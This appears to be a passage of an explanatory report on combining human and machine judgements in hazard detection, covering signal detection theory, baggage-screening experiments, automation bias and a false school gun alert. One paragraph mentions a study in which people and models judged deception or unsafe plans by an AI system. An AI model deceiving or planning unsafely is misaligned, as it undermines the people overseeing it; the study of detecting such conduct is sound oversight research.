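Combining graded evidence works better than combining yes-or-no answers. If this person and machine had independent evidence and set equal false alarm rates that combined to 9% under the either rule, they would miss about 22% of hazards. Weighing their graded evidence together would cut the misses to 12%.

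Two observers' errors are less correlated than the evidence they base their judgements on. If one observer misses 20% of hazards and the other misses 10%, an evidence correlation of 0.4 produces an error correlation of only about 0.2, and about 4.4% of hazards are missed by both observers. An error correlation of 0.4 would require an evidence correlation of about 0.7. The formula for d′ uses the evidence correlation, so putting an error correlation into it overestimates the benefit of combining the two observers.

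### Testing pairs on distorted photographs

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured these correlations in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They took 1,200 photographs of everyday objects in 16 categories and distorted each at four levels of severity, making 4,800 images. A group of 145 people gave 28,997 answers and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same images, and the researchers trained several versions of each to cope more or less well with the distortion.

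Their statistical model assumes that every observer has a hidden evidence score for each category, and it estimates the correlation between two observers' scores. This correlation was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. In their model, the discriminability of a human–machine pair follows the same formula as above.

Steyvers and colleagues set a higher standard for complementarity than most researchers do. A person paired with a network had to outperform both a pair of people and a pair of different networks. The mixed pairs met this standard only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. A person paired with AlexNet, the weakest network, sometimes did worse than two people.

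The earlier example shows why the range is narrow. With an evidence correlation of 0.4, the person and the machine together reach a d′ of 2.14, which is better than either alone. But two machines with a d′ of 2.0 each and an evidence correlation of 0.7 reach 2.17. To beat them, the person would need a d′ of at least about 1.57, or 79% of one machine's. This stricter comparison makes sense when the alternative is to buy a second program, or when two people already do the job, as in breast screening.

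Confidence ratings made the combined judgements considerably more accurate. On the most distorted images, human–machine pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their answers. Adding the people's confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the networks' confidence instead raised it to 70.7%. Accuracy was 74.8% when the model used both and allowed for the categories that each observer tended to confuse. An employer could therefore improve a combined system by asking people how sure they are.

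The networks in this experiment used designs from 2012 to 2017, so their accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. The condition for complementarity is general, but the correlation has to be measured again for each new model.

*Balancing Humans and Machines* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to groups of several people and several networks, with all scores counting equally, and found a similar pattern. Accuracy rose with the size of the group but levelled off. Adding networks to a fixed number of people eventually made the predicted result worse, probably because the networks' shared errors began to outweigh the people's contribution. In one task, the best group of five had two people and three networks.

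When observers are equally good and every pair has the same correlation, the group's d′ cannot exceed one observer's d′ divided by the square root of that correlation. For machines with a d′ of 2.0 and a correlation of 0.7, the limit is 2.0 / √0.7, or about 2.39, however many machines an operator combines. One such machine and one person with a d′ of 1.5 would exceed that limit if their evidence were independent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated answers from one AI model had nearly identical errors, and that different models' errors were still substantially correlated. The correlation also differed between good and bad cases, so an operator should measure it separately for harmless and hazardous images.

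### Using a person's record of errors

People often say what they see without rating their confidence. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) combine such answers with a machine's probabilities in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. They first build a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the person gives each answer for each true category. For hazard detection, the table contains only the person's hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection rates.

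The rule then updates the machine's estimate with the person's answer:

combined odds of a hazard = machine's odds × (how often the person gives this answer to hazardous images / how often to harmless ones)

For a person with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a flag multiplies the odds of a hazard by 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. A pass multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21. If a calibrated machine gives a 10% chance of a hazard, or odds of 1 to 9, the chance rises to 64% when the person flags the image and falls to 2.3% when the person passes it.

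If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any image whose combined chance of showing a hazard is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. An image that the machine rates at 10% is then flagged only if the person flags it. An image rated at 30% is flagged even if the person passes it, because its combined chance is still 8%. An image rated at 0.1% is not flagged even if the person flags it, because its combined chance is only 1.6%. Where a machine's scores cover this whole range, the rule can therefore find hazards that the "both" rule would miss and avoid some of the "either" rule's false alarms.

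Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on the distorted photographs and on CIFAR-10, the small pictures described in the previous section. In one comparison on each collection, the combination made far fewer errors than either the person or the network alone, even though the network was less accurate than the person.

| Images | Person's error rate | Network's error rate | Combined error rate |
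|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures | 4.6% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Distorted photographs | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

Combining two networks in a similar way often gave no improvement over the better one. When a person and a network were combined, the error rate also depended on the network's confidence. Making the network overconfident without changing its answers moved the combined error rate towards the network's own, while making it underconfident moved the rate towards the person's.

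The method needed only ten labelled images to set up, because it started from the assumption that the person was about as accurate as the network and equally good at every category. Ten would not be enough for rare hazards. At a base rate of 4.2%, ten images would usually contain no hazards, so they would provide no information about the person's hit rate.

The confusion matrix also has to be measured under working conditions. In the mammography experiment described earlier, radiologists missed far more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. A radiologist's "clear" should divide the odds of cancer by about six according to the laboratory results, but by less than three according to the clinical results. A hospital that used the laboratory figures would trust its radiologists' "clear" judgements too much.

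Finally, the method assumes that the person's errors are independent of the machine's. If both mistake a tangle of cables for a detonator, the rule counts the same misleading evidence twice. Suppose that, for the earlier pair, the person's misses have a correlation of 0.4 with the machine's, and so do their false alarms. Once the machine has flagged an image, a flag from the person should then multiply the odds of a hazard by about 2.6, but the rule multiplies them by 16.

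Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, found signs of this double counting when they used the distorted photographs. They varied how well calibrated a network was and combined each version's output with human answers. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combination. In a test on pictures of skin lesions with simulated human experts, better calibration did improve the combined results when the expert knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, none of which the network had. The method therefore works best when people have information that the machine lacks. A screener might have such information if they can see where a passenger is travelling, but may not if they see only the same X-ray as the machine.

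### The no-free-lunch theorem

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that no rule for combining a person's judgement with a machine's works for every person and every machine, even when both are well calibrated.

"A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration" considers two or more observers who each give a calibrated probability that an image is, say, hazardous. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into a yes or no and is judged by its accuracy, with misses and false alarms counting equally. The paper calls a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate observer, for any set of images and observers. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. The paper proves that every reliable rule must follow one particular observer for every image, except possibly when that observer gives exactly 50% or another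 observer is completely certain.

A small example, built like their proof, shows how averaging can fail. The table describes 34 images, 28 of which contain hazards.

| Number of images | Person's estimate | Machine's estimate | Average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 60% | Harmless |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 60% | Harmless |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | 90% | Hazard |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | 90% | Hazard |
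| 2 | 40% | 100% | 70% | Hazard |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 70% | Hazard |

Both observers are perfectly calibrated. For example, 12 of the 15 images that the person rates at 80% contain hazards. If each observer flags images rated above 50%, each makes five errors: three false alarms and two missed hazards. The average of their two estimates is above 50% for every image, so averaging flags all 34 and makes six errors. Following the more confident observer gives the same result.

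The rule fails because calibration describes each observer separately. One observer's estimate of 80% is right on average, but not for images that the other observer rates at 40%. An operator who had recorded both estimates for enough past images would notice that images with this combination were always harmless, and a rule based on those records would make no errors.

The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on calibration alone, but Peng and colleagues point to three ways a combination can still succeed. One observer can make all the decisions except where the other is completely certain, as when a machine overrules a referee on an obvious line call. The observers' judgements may be independent, although no one can assume this of a person and a machine looking at the same image. Or the operator can learn from cases that both observers have judged and whose right answers are known.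 Such data are hard to collect for rare hazards.

The theorem also has limits as a guide to hazard detection. A rule that fails in some imaginable setting may still work well at a particular airport. The proof covers only accuracy with all errors weighted equally. Peng and colleagues leave open other ways of counting errors, though they note that averaging is reliable when predictions are scored by the squared error of their probabilities. They do not extend the result to tasks with more than two categories, such as those in the experiments on everyday objects.

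### Tests with current models

Recent experiments suggest that people and AI models still make different mistakes, but that combining their judgements by a fixed rule often fails to take advantage of this. The largest experiment used text tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by an AI system, so the results may not apply to images. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and the Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time.

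The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. On 12.7% of all items, unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have got those items right as well as the ones Sonnet got right, for an accuracy of 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between people's judgements and a model's. Some rules used the more confident source, some used the people's judgement when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and others predicted from both confidence scores which source would be right. They tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. In half of these combinations,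 the people had received AI help, which made their errors more like the model's. The average is therefore a harsher test of the rules than one based only on separate judgements.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a slightly better result in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where a rule based on confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so the rule had little basis for choosing the person's answer over the AI's. The image classifiers in the earlier experiments had more informative confidence scores, which probably explains much of the success of combining judgements there.

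The either rule raises an alarm whenever at least one observer flags an image, so it misses a hazard only when both observers miss it. It doesn't need confidence scores to determine which observer is right. An operator with unreliable scores can therefore still use it to reduce misses, provided there are enough staff to check the additional false alarms.

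## How people respond to machine alarms in baggage screening and camera surveillance

The fixed rules in the previous section combine judgements that the person and the machine make separately. But at many checkpoints and in camera control rooms, the person sees the machine's alarm before deciding whether to act on it. The result then depends on how the person treats alarms and how carefully they search when there is no alarm.

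### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting on the machine's alarms. Researchers usually measure it as the share of images with an alarm that the person also flags. Reliance means treating the absence of an alarm as proof of safety, and they usually measure it as the share of images without an alarm that the person passes.

People who have experienced many false alarms may start to ignore alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The opposite problem is automation bias, where people follow a machine's wrong output when their own judgement would have been right. They may act on a false alarm (an error of commission) or miss a hazard because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which students monitored simulated flight instruments.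 Many followed a faulty aid even though the researchers had told them that every other instrument was completely reliable.

A low base rate encourages people both to ignore alarms and to trust the machine when it gives no alarm, because in their everyday experience most alarms are false and missed hazards are rare. Take the explosives detector from earlier sections, with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%. At a base rate of 4.2%, 73% of its alarms are false, but only 1.2% of the images it passes contain a bomb. If 1 in 10,000 bags contained a bomb, a screener who inspected 24,000 bags a year would see about 2,200 alarms, of which about two would be real. The screener would come across a bomb that the detector had missed only about once every 20 months.

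### An experiment with bombs hidden in electronics

The detector's figures come from a 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues on how professional screeners use such an aid. They recruited 100 screeners at an international airport and analysed results from 98. Each screener inspected 384 X-ray images, with up to 15 seconds per image. Sixteen images contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife, always built into a laptop or another electrical device such as a kettle. The detector searched only for explosives and marked suspicious areas with a red frame. It marked 12 of the 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms.

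The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three groups. The first worked without the detector and saw the electronics in separate trays, which many airports still require. The second also saw them in trays but had the detector's help. The third had the detector's help but saw the electronics inside packed bags, which made the bombs harder to see. Screeners with the detector knew its hit and false alarm rates and had practised on 56 images with feedback.

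| Screeners' response | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs with an alarm that they flagged | 58% | 46% |
| Harmless images with an alarm that they flagged | 13% | 8% |
| Bombs without an alarm that they missed | 60% | 82% |
| Harmless images without an alarm that they passed | 91% | 97% |

The detector marked 75% of the bombs. In trays, screeners using it found 58% of the marked bombs and 40% of the unmarked ones, for an overall hit rate of about 54% (0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.40). In bags, their overall hit rate was about 39%. Screeners with the detector found more bombs in trays than screeners without it, which is augmentation. But in both trays and bags, they found far fewer than the 75% that the detector marked.

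The detector's help also nearly doubled the screeners' false alarm rate, to about 9%, when electronics were in trays. When electronics were in bags, the rate was less than half of that. Screeners therefore flagged fewer bombs and fewer harmless images in the harder bag images, which suggests that they used a stricter criterion. The rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 for trays and 1.5 for bags. The corrected measure, d_a, is about 0.9 for trays and slightly lower for bags, at about 0.8. These values are approximate because some of the false alarms came from screeners who thought they had seen a gun or knife.

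Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag that triggers an alarm for a further search, whatever the screener thinks of the image. If the screeners had done this and treated all the other images as before, they would have caught about 85% of the bombs in trays and 80% of those in bags. They would also have sent about 17% of the harmless trays and 12% of the harmless bags for a search. This is the "either" rule from the previous section, and it would have roughly doubled the number of bombs found in bags.

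There is weaker evidence that screeners relied too much on the detector when it gave no alarm. Huegli and colleagues conclude that over-reliance made screeners miss most of the bombs that did not trigger an alarm. However, each screener saw only four such bombs, and no group inspected packed bags without the detector. Screeners might have missed most of those four bombs even without the detector, because the bombs were hard to see.

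### Why screeners ignore true alarms

Two years earlier, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger had tested whether screeners' compliance with alarms depends on how often the alarms are real. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), they gave each of 122 screeners one of three simulated explosives detectors. The first resembled the machines then in use. The second raised fewer false alarms but missed more explosives, and the third imitated a policy of switching the detector on for only a quarter of bags. The results are in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021).

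| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that were real | Alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in use | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The share of alarms that screeners acted on was about the same as the share that were real. The 2022 results for trays also fit this pattern, since screeners acted on about 25% of alarms and 26% were real. For bags, they acted on only 18% of alarms.

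Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is a poor strategy when the alarm is the only information available. If 30% of alarms are real and a screener follows 30% of them at random, the screener is right 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%, of the time. A screener who ignored every alarm would be right 70% of the time, and one who followed every alarm would catch every bomb the machine marked. The screeners did better than random because they followed true alarms more often than false ones. They cleared most of the first detector's false alarms, so their own false alarm rate was about the same with all three detectors.

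Even so, screeners ignored about half of the first detector's true alarms on bare explosives, which are blocks of explosive without a battery, wires or detonator. On an X-ray, these often look like any other organic material. Complete bombs were easier to recognise, and screeners found 79–88% of them, even with the third detector. That detector marked only 21% of complete bombs, so most of the ones screeners found with it had no alarm. When people can recognise a hazard themselves, they don't automatically take the absence of an alarm to mean that a bag is safe.

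Alarms would be much less credible in daily work than in this experiment. CASRA estimates that real or simulated explosives appear in 1–2% of X-ray images at checkpoints, nearly all of them projected images or covert tests. If they appeared in 1.5% of images, only about 6% of the first detector's alarms and 15% of the second's would be correct. If screeners' compliance still matched the share of alarms that were correct, they would ignore most correct alarms. A detector with an 80% hit rate would need a false alarm rate of about 1.2% for half of its alarms to be correct. CASRA expected newer 3D scanners to bring false alarm rates below 5%, which would help, but at 5% about four in five alarms would still be false.

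False alarms may cause problems with checked baggage as well as hand luggage. The US National Academies point to studies suggesting that screeners who get frequent false alarms on checked baggage may come to expect a harmless cause, making them less likely to identify a real threat.

### How an ideal screener would use the alarms

In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) compared people's results with the predictions of several statistical models of joint decision-making. They replicated earlier findings that people make poor use of automated aids, performing below the statistical ideal.

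According to signal detection theory, an ideal screener would use a lenient criterion after an alarm and a strict one after silence. An alarm from the 2022 detector multiplies the odds of a bomb by 0.75 / 0.09, or 8.3, while silence multiplies them by 0.25 / 0.91, or about 0.27. The table assumes a screener with a d′ of 1.5, evidence independent of the detector's, a base rate of 4.2% and a miss about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

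| Situation | Bombs flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 56% | 9% |
| Detector raises an alarm | 94% | 53% |
| Detector is silent | 24% | 1.4% |
| All images, with the detector | 77% | 6% |

With the detector, the ideal screener finds many more bombs and raises fewer false alarms. But this screener misses 76% of the bombs that the detector misses, compared with 44% when working alone. These extra misses are acceptable because the overall results are better. A high miss rate when the detector raises no alarm therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a screener has become careless.

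Real screeners differed from the ideal mainly in what they did after an alarm. With electronics in trays, they flagged 9% of harmless images when the detector raised no alarm and 13% when it did. Their criterion for flagging an image therefore shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 2.3 for the ideal screener. The screeners seem to have used the detector too little, although the ideal depends on how serious each kind of error is assumed to be and on the two sources of evidence being independent.

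### Explanations other than complacency

Alberdi and colleagues argue that complacency is only one possible reason why people miss hazards that a machine has also missed. Complacency, a common explanation, means that people have handed over responsibility to the machine and stopped checking. The researchers' evidence comes mainly from older breast-screening software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Earlier studies had found that, on average, the software either helped or had no effect. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some radiologists' errors on some cases and increased other radiologists' errors on other cases, and that it could do harm even when radiologists said they distrusted it.

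One alternative is that radiologists search the rest of the image less thoroughly, because examining each false mark leaves them less time and because they may learn that unmarked areas are usually harmless. Another is that they apply a stricter criterion for recall. A screening programme can recall only so many women, so radiologists who recall extra patients because of the marks may compensate by recalling fewer patients without marks, including some whose doubtful shadows would once have led to a recall.

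People can also use the marks for a purpose they were not designed for. The software in Alberdi's study was meant to draw attention to areas a radiologist might have overlooked, and the rules said that a radiologist who had already decided to recall a woman should not change that decision because of the marks. A radiologist who cancels a recall because the software marked nothing is instead using it as a second opinion.

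The software can cause a radiologist to miss a tumour that it marked correctly. If the marks around the tumour are obviously false, the radiologist may dismiss the correct one too. A warning against complacency would make this worse, because the radiologist already trusts the software too little.

Making people record a provisional decision before they see the machine's output should help if they have been cutting their searches short. It may not help if they have adopted a stricter criterion, and the extra step could add to the time pressure. Alberdi and colleagues say their list of possible causes is incomplete, and they do not estimate how common each one is. An employer could investigate which cause is at work by tracking eye movements. Someone who never looks at a missed hazard has searched too little, while someone who looks at it for a long time and then passes it has probably judged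 the evidence too weak.

Trust questionnaires seem less useful for this purpose. In the 2022 baggage experiment, screeners' ratings of their trust in the detector did not reliably predict their compliance or reliance.

### Automatic searches of alarmed bags

An airport can keep screeners from ignoring alarms by automatically sending bags that trigger one for a search. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments with screeners from two international airports, comparing this approach with screeners who judged each alarm on the screen and screeners who had no detector. Automatic decisions gave the best detection, with a slightly higher false alarm rate that the researchers considered acceptable in practice.

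Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, and the detector helped them only with bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job found considerably more of both with it. An airport with high staff turnover may therefore gain more from a detector than a test on its most experienced staff would suggest.

According to CASRA, airports in most countries that used these detectors had adopted automatic decisions by 2021. Some still let screeners clear alarms because searching every alarmed bag takes too long. CASRA considers it impractical to search 20% of bags but cites simulations suggesting that a checkpoint can search 5% without extra staff. Where fewer than half of alarms are real, it recommends either automatic decisions or clearly instructing screeners to send on every alarmed bag. Screeners should still inspect all the images, because the detector misses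 some bombs that people can recognise.

An instruction is the weaker of these remedies because a screener under time pressure can still disobey it. None of the three Huegli experiments tested whether screeners would follow such an instruction.

### Alarms in the wrong place

An explosives detector can raise an alarm on a harmless object in a bag that contains a knife. Researchers call such an alarm a miscue. The detector is wrong about the explosive, but the bag still needs a search. The 2022 experiment had no miscues, because no image with a gun or knife had a red frame.

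In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 99 professional screeners who each inspected 534 images. In every group, the detector correctly marked 48 of 64 bombs and raised 32 incorrect alarms. One group's incorrect alarms were all on harmless bags, another's were all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and a third group had 16 of each.

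Screeners who saw miscues missed knives more often than those who did not, by about 8 percentage points. The effect on guns, which are easier to recognise, was smaller and less consistent. Some screeners may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the marked object, much as radiologists can after finding one abnormality, an error known as satisfaction of search. The researchers did not track eye movements, so they could not confirm this.

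Screeners who saw both kinds of incorrect alarm did no better than those who saw only miscues, even though they saw half as many miscues. In the miscue-only group, an alarm without a visible bomb always meant there was a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag, and some screeners may have worked this out. Real detectors produce both kinds of incorrect alarm, so screeners at work could not rely on this pattern.

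These screeners found 90–93% of the bombs, while the detector found 75%. Even if they acted on every true alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs the detector missed. Screeners in 2022 had missed most of such bombs, probably mainly because the bombs were built into electronic devices that concealed their parts. The 2025 study merged bombs into images of ordinary bags, where trained screeners usually recognise them. Alarms were also more credible in 2025, when 60% were real. An airport that tests an aid only with easy bombs could therefore wrongly conclude that its screeners will also find the well-hidden bombs the machine misses.

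Automatic searches would prevent some of the misses caused by miscues, but only if they look for more than explosives, because swabbing a bag for traces of explosive would not reveal a knife.

### Systems that recognise weapons by shape

Airports are now adopting newer software that also marks guns, knives and other prohibited items by their shape. *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* (Bielby, 2026) reported in January that the airport was introducing such software to help staff evaluate X-ray images. In April, the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which tests security equipment, certified a system from Smiths Detection. The approval includes "alarm-only" screening, where images without an alarm need no human inspection (Bielby, 2026, *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*). ECAC (2026) also lists software from SeeTrue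 for two scanners made by other companies.

When an alarm miscues a screener by marking a harmless object in a bag that also contains a knife, a weapons detector could reduce the harm by marking the knife too. But weapons detectors also add false alarms. If an explosives detector and a weapons detector each flag 5% of harmless bags independently, together they flag 9.75%, almost double the share that CASRA says a checkpoint can search without extra staff.

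There is less evidence on how screeners use automated aids. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) tested an early version with 30 certified screeners and 31 students, who looked for guns and knives. Half of the participants had an aid that they could set to mark the whole bag or the exact location, or switch off. The aid raised an alarm on every image with a weapon, but it sometimes marked the wrong object or a harmless bag.

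The aid improved the students' detection but not the screeners', although the screeners agreed with it more often. The researchers suggest that students used the aid to make their decisions, while screeners used it to confirm decisions they had already made. High compliance does not necessarily mean that an aid is helping, since people who can already see the gun will agree with a correct alarm. The images were greyscale and half contained a weapon, so the results may not carry over to a working checkpoint.

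Explaining AI software to baggage screeners may not be enough to improve their use of it. In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about such a system. Those given detailed information knew more facts about the system, but they did not trust it more and were no better at explaining why it had been right or wrong about particular images. An experiment this small could have missed a modest benefit. Staufer and colleagues suggest discussing examples of the system's decisions with screeners and letting them practise with it.

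CASRA has also run an eye-tracking experiment on how these systems change where screeners look and for how long. Its results should help show whether red frames around weapons make people search the rest of the bag less.

### Gun-detecting cameras

A false alarm from a school camera can do much more harm than one at a baggage checkpoint. The checkpoint alarm usually leads to a bag search a few metres away, while the camera alarm can pass through several people and end with armed police responding.

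*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes software from the company Omnilert that checks footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like guns. If an alert reaches a set threshold, the company's staff review it before passing it to the school's security personnel, who decide whether to involve the police. By spring 2024, Baltimore County, Maryland, had installed the software in all 165 of its schools and connected it to more than 7,000 cameras.

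With so many cameras, even a tiny false alarm rate produces regular alerts. If the software checked one frame per second from each of 7,000 cameras, it would examine about 605 million frames a day. At one false alarm per 100 million frames, it would produce about six false alarms a day. If someone carried a visible gun at one of the schools once a month and the software always detected it, about one alert in 180 would be real. These rates are only an illustration, but they show why someone needs to check the alerts.

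On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School. He had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and found only the empty bag. The times in the table below come from Particle News's summary of district records. The claim about Omnilert's reviewers comes from a lawsuit that four students filed in November 2026, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). No court has tested the claim.

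| Time | Step | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software flags the bag as a gun | No, this was a false alarm |
| Soon after | Omnilert's reviewers forward the alert | No, according to the lawsuit |
| By 7:06 p.m. | The district's safety staff cancel the alert | Yes |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert, unaware that staff have cancelled it | No |
| About 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive and detain the students | No, there was no gun |

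An Omnilert spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. The lawsuit says the software's confidence score was 90%, but when guns are rare, a gun can still be very unlikely at that score, as explained earlier.

If the lawsuit is right about the reviewers, automation bias may explain their mistake. They may also have been following a sensible policy of forwarding anything doubtful because the school would check it again. A lenient first check does little harm if the second is strict and its decision is final.

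The second check was quick and correct, but its result did not reach everyone who had received the alarm. According to AFRO, the principal contacted a police officer based at the school, who called the county police. That was 11 minutes after the safety staff had cancelled the alert. In a CNN story carried by the television station KVIA, the police department later said its officers had responded to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". By then, a doubtful machine alert had been passed on as a report from a person, with no sign that anyone had reviewed and rejected it.

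The state's Inspector General for Education investigated and found that the school had failed to delegate authority properly and that the principal had apparently never received training on the system, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. The students' lawsuit claims that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The district has since introduced annual retraining and clarified who should escalate an alert outside school hours.

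Less than three weeks later, on 7 November, the software raised another false alarm at Parkville High School in the same district. Police moved students and searched the building but found no threat, as Gwilliam (2025) reports in *AI alert system that mistook student’s Doritos for a gun*. Retraining staff can improve how they respond to alerts, but it doesn't reduce the number of false alerts.

The advice for explosives detectors, to act on every alarm, would be dangerous for gun alerts from school cameras. An unnecessary bag search takes a few minutes, but an unnecessary armed response could get a student shot. A school should have someone look at the footage before it calls the police, and a cancellation should go automatically to everyone who received the alert. If the police are already on their way, they need to know whether a person has seen a gun or only the software has flagged one.

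Human reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real gun. This may become more likely when they look at false alerts all day, as it may for baggage screeners whose detector is usually wrong. The Kenwood incident provides no evidence either way, because no gun was present. A district could test this by having someone carry a replica gun past a camera in an empty school, with the police informed in advance, and recording at which steps it is detected.

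### Wildfire cameras

Wildfire detection by camera follows a similar sequence. Software flags possible smoke, an operator looks at the picture, and a dispatcher decides whether to send a crew. Fog, dust and low cloud can look like smoke.

Suppose a network has 1,000 cameras that each take a picture every minute, and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of the pictures that show no smoke. That would produce about 1,440 false alerts a day, which would take 12 hours to check at 30 seconds each. With ten real fires a day, the operator would see more than 140 false alerts for each fire, enough to encourage the cry-wolf effect.

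Unlike a screener with a 15-second limit, the operator can wait for the next picture. Smoke from a growing fire will usually still be visible a minute later. False alarms in successive pictures are correlated, because a fog bank that looks like smoke in one picture will often look like smoke in the next. Requiring three alarms in a row therefore won't eliminate nearly all false alarms, as it would if they were independent. A second camera on another hill may give better evidence, since it shows the same place from a different angle and against a different background.

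Waiting for more pictures delays the response to a real fire, so the right number depends on conditions. On a hot, windy day, fires are more likely and spread faster, so it makes sense to act on weaker evidence. Sending one engine to investigate is much less harmful than sending armed officers to a school, so a fire service can accept more false alarms after the human check.

To judge a network of fire-detection cameras, fire services need to know what share of fires it detects before anyone phones, how many minutes it saves, and how many false alerts each operator has to check per shift. A supplier's hit rate and false alarm rate per picture are not enough to work these out. A camera that misses the first five pictures of a fire and flags the sixth has a poor hit rate per picture, but its alert may still come before the first emergency call. Fire services should measure the delay until a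 crew sets out, because an early alert saves no time if it sits unread among hundreds of false ones.

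## When a person advised by a machine outperforms both

In the baggage experiment with electronics in trays, screeners with an explosives detector found more bombs than screeners without one, but fewer than the detector marked. Augmentation like this is common when a person sees a machine's advice and makes the final decision. Complementarity, where the advised person outperforms both the machine and an unaided person, is much rarer because it requires people to tell when the machine is wrong.

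### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person received the AI's output and then decided.

To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. The 106 experiments gave 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions.

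| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

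The last row is the one closest to hazard detection, where the options are to flag an image or pass it.

In one study, people classifying pictures of birds were right 90% of the time with an AI's advice, compared with 81% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone. The same study included the fake hotel reviews described earlier, where advised people did worse than the AI, even though the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, although they did not test this.

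The average is a poor forecast for any particular checkpoint or hospital, because the results varied far more than chance would explain. Comparing the advised person with the better of the person and the machine alone is also slightly harsh, because the higher of two noisy scores is partly luck and tends to overstate true ability. Some experiments used as few as 15 images, which makes their scores especially noisy.

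*AutoAnalysis*, the newer review by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers generative AI. AI agents did nearly all of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made small checks. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of those effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone. In those cases, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). More than 90% of the results therefore cannot show whether the AI alone would have done better than the combination.

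### Feedback and explanations

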